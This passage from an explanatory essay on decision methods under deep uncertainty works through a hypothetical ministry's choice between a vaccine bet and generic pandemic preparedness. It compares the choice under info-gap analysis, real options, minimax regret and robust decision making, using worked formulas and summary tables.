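For an info-gap analysis, the ministry has to decide which hazard it expects. Suppose its best estimate is A. The hazard that arrives may differ from A in ways that a vaccine against A cannot handle, so let *h* be the share of the hazard that is novel. At 0 the hazard is exactly A, and at 1 it has nothing in common with A. The bet on A removes 90% of the damage from the familiar share and none from the rest, so its loss is

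10 + 10(1 − *h*) + 100*h* = 20 + 90*h*

Generic preparedness removes half the damage in either case, so the loss is 60 whatever *h* is. The next table shows how large the novel share can be before each plan exceeds the ministry's limit.

| Largest acceptable loss | Robustness of the bet on A | Robustness of generic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking switches at a limit of 60, where the robustness of generic preparedness jumps from 0 to 1. A ministry that cannot accept a loss of 60 has to hope that the hazard resembles A, since the loss under generic preparedness would exceed its limit even if the estimate were right. Ben-Haim calls choices like this innovation dilemmas, because the option with the better predicted outcome is usually a new, less understood technology. Here the more uncertain option is a vaccine against a familiar disease,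 and its uncertainty comes from the hazard instead of the technology.

The ministry also needs a reason for its limit. Ben-Haim observes that some requirements come from outside, such as a regulator's maximum failure rate, while others become clear only when people who want the best outcome consider what would satisfy them. The ministry might start from the largest loss the government could cover without cutting other services. If that figure is near 60, a small revision could reverse the decision.

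Generic preparedness gets its perfect score at a limit of 70 on the assumption that it works as well against the novel share as against the familiar one. If it removes only *r*% of the damage from the novel share, its loss is 60 + (50 − *r*)*h*, and at a limit of 70 it is more robust than the bet only when *r* is above 32. If it does nothing against the novel share, the bet is more robust at every limit from 20 up to 110.

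Once both plans can do worse than expected, the analyst also has to decide how quickly each might get worse as *h* grows. McPhail and colleagues point out that info-gap analysis assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. A ministry has no reason to believe masks and a vaccine would lose effectiveness at the same rate.

Changing the best estimate has a larger effect than any of these adjustments. If the ministry expected B, the same calculation would apply to the bet on B. If it expected something unlike either named hazard, both bets would fail from the start at any limit below 110, and generic preparedness would meet any limit of 60 or more.

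### Real options

Suppose the ministry can adapt its generic capacity once it knows which hazard has arrived, for example by switching a vaccine factory to the right product. Adapting costs another 10 and reduces the damage from 50 to 20. The ministry would adapt whenever a hazard arrived, because spending 10 would save 30, and its total loss would be 40 instead of 60.

Valuing the option requires two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a hazard arrives and *q* the chance that it is A if one does. The expected losses are:

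- 10 + 30*p* for generic preparedness with the option to adapt
- 10 + 50*p* for generic preparedness without it
- 10 + *p*(100 − 90*q*) for the bet on A
- 100*p* for doing nothing

The next table compares generic preparedness with the bet on A and with doing nothing.

| | Without the option to adapt | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| Generic preparedness beats the bet on A if *q* is | below 0.56 | below 0.78 |
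| Generic preparedness beats doing nothing if *p* is | above 0.20 | above 0.14 |

As in the opening example, the chance that a hazard arrives at all doesn't affect the choice between generic preparedness and the bet. Suppose the experts are 70% sure that the next hazard will be A. The ministry should buy the bet if its generic capacity is fixed, and generic preparedness if it can adapt that capacity. It can make this comparison without describing C, but it has to judge how likely the hazard is to be something other than A, and assume that adaptation would work against whatever arrives.

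The option reduces the expected loss by 20*p*, so if the chance of a hazard is 30%, the ministry should pay up to 6 extra at the start for adaptable capacity. The option is worth less if adaptation might fail or come too late. If the ministry has to pay before it knows whether adaptation will work, a failed attempt brings the total loss to 70. With a 65% chance of success, which Glennerster and colleagues assumed for each vaccine platform, generic preparedness beats the bet only if *q* is below 0.66 and beats doing nothing only if *p* is above 0.17. If adaptation came so late that 40 or more of the damage remained, the ministry would gain nothing from it.

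Engineering options analysis, a related approach, is one of the five methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the 2019 book edited by Marchau, Walker and colleagues. In this example, though, the ministry must still judge whether *p* and *q* are above or below the thresholds before it can rank its plans.

Once the ministry has identified the option, it can also include it in the other three methods, assuming again that adaptation always works:

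- Under minimax regret, the largest regret of generic preparedness falls from 40 to 20. If adaptation always leaves a fifth of the damage, A's damage would have to exceed 800, instead of 225, before the bet on A ranked first.
- In the RDM test, generic preparedness passes in all 20 futures, provided that adaptation works however poor the original capacity was.
- In the info-gap analysis, generic preparedness becomes the more robust plan at a limit of 40 instead of 60.

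### What the ministry had to supply

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure of robustness to the type of problem. They recommend pass-or-fail measures where there is a hard limit, as when a city must not run out of water, and regret where planners also worry about building too much. The worse the consequences of failure, the more attention they would give to extreme futures. A preparedness budget fits all of these descriptions, because hospitals have a fixed number of beds, unused stockpiles waste money, and failure can kill many people. The ministry therefore has reason to try more than one method and check what would change each answer.

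The final table uses the original version of generic preparedness except in the last row, which includes the option to adapt. Damages are 100 unless the table gives another figure.

| Method | What the ministry had to supply | Plan ranked first | What would reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | The loss from every plan in every future, including C, and a complete list of plans | Generic preparedness | Damage from A above 225, or above 125 if nobody offers a bet on B |
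| Minimax regret with membership (damage of 300 from A and 600 from C) | The same, plus a degree of membership for each hazard | Generic preparedness, if C's membership is above 0.4 and the others have 1 | A membership for C below 0.4, or a lower ceiling on how well generic preparedness could work against C |
| Robust decision making | A range of effectiveness for generic preparedness, a way to sample it and a limit on losses | Generic preparedness, which passes in 14 of 20 futures | A limit of at least 20 but below 40, effectiveness values from 0% to 40%, or a new plan that splits the money between the two bets |
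| Info-gap analysis | A best estimate (A), a description of how the hazard might differ from it and a limit on losses | The bet on A for limits from 20 up to 60, and generic preparedness from 60 up to 110 | A limit on the other side of 60, a different best estimate or, at a limit of 70, generic preparedness that removes less than 32% of the novel damage |
| Real options | The chance of a hazard, the chance that it is A, and the cost and effect of adapting | Generic preparedness, if *q* is below 0.78 and *p* is above 0.14 | A value of *q* above 0.78 or of *p* below 0.14; without the option, these thresholds become 0.56 and 0.20 |
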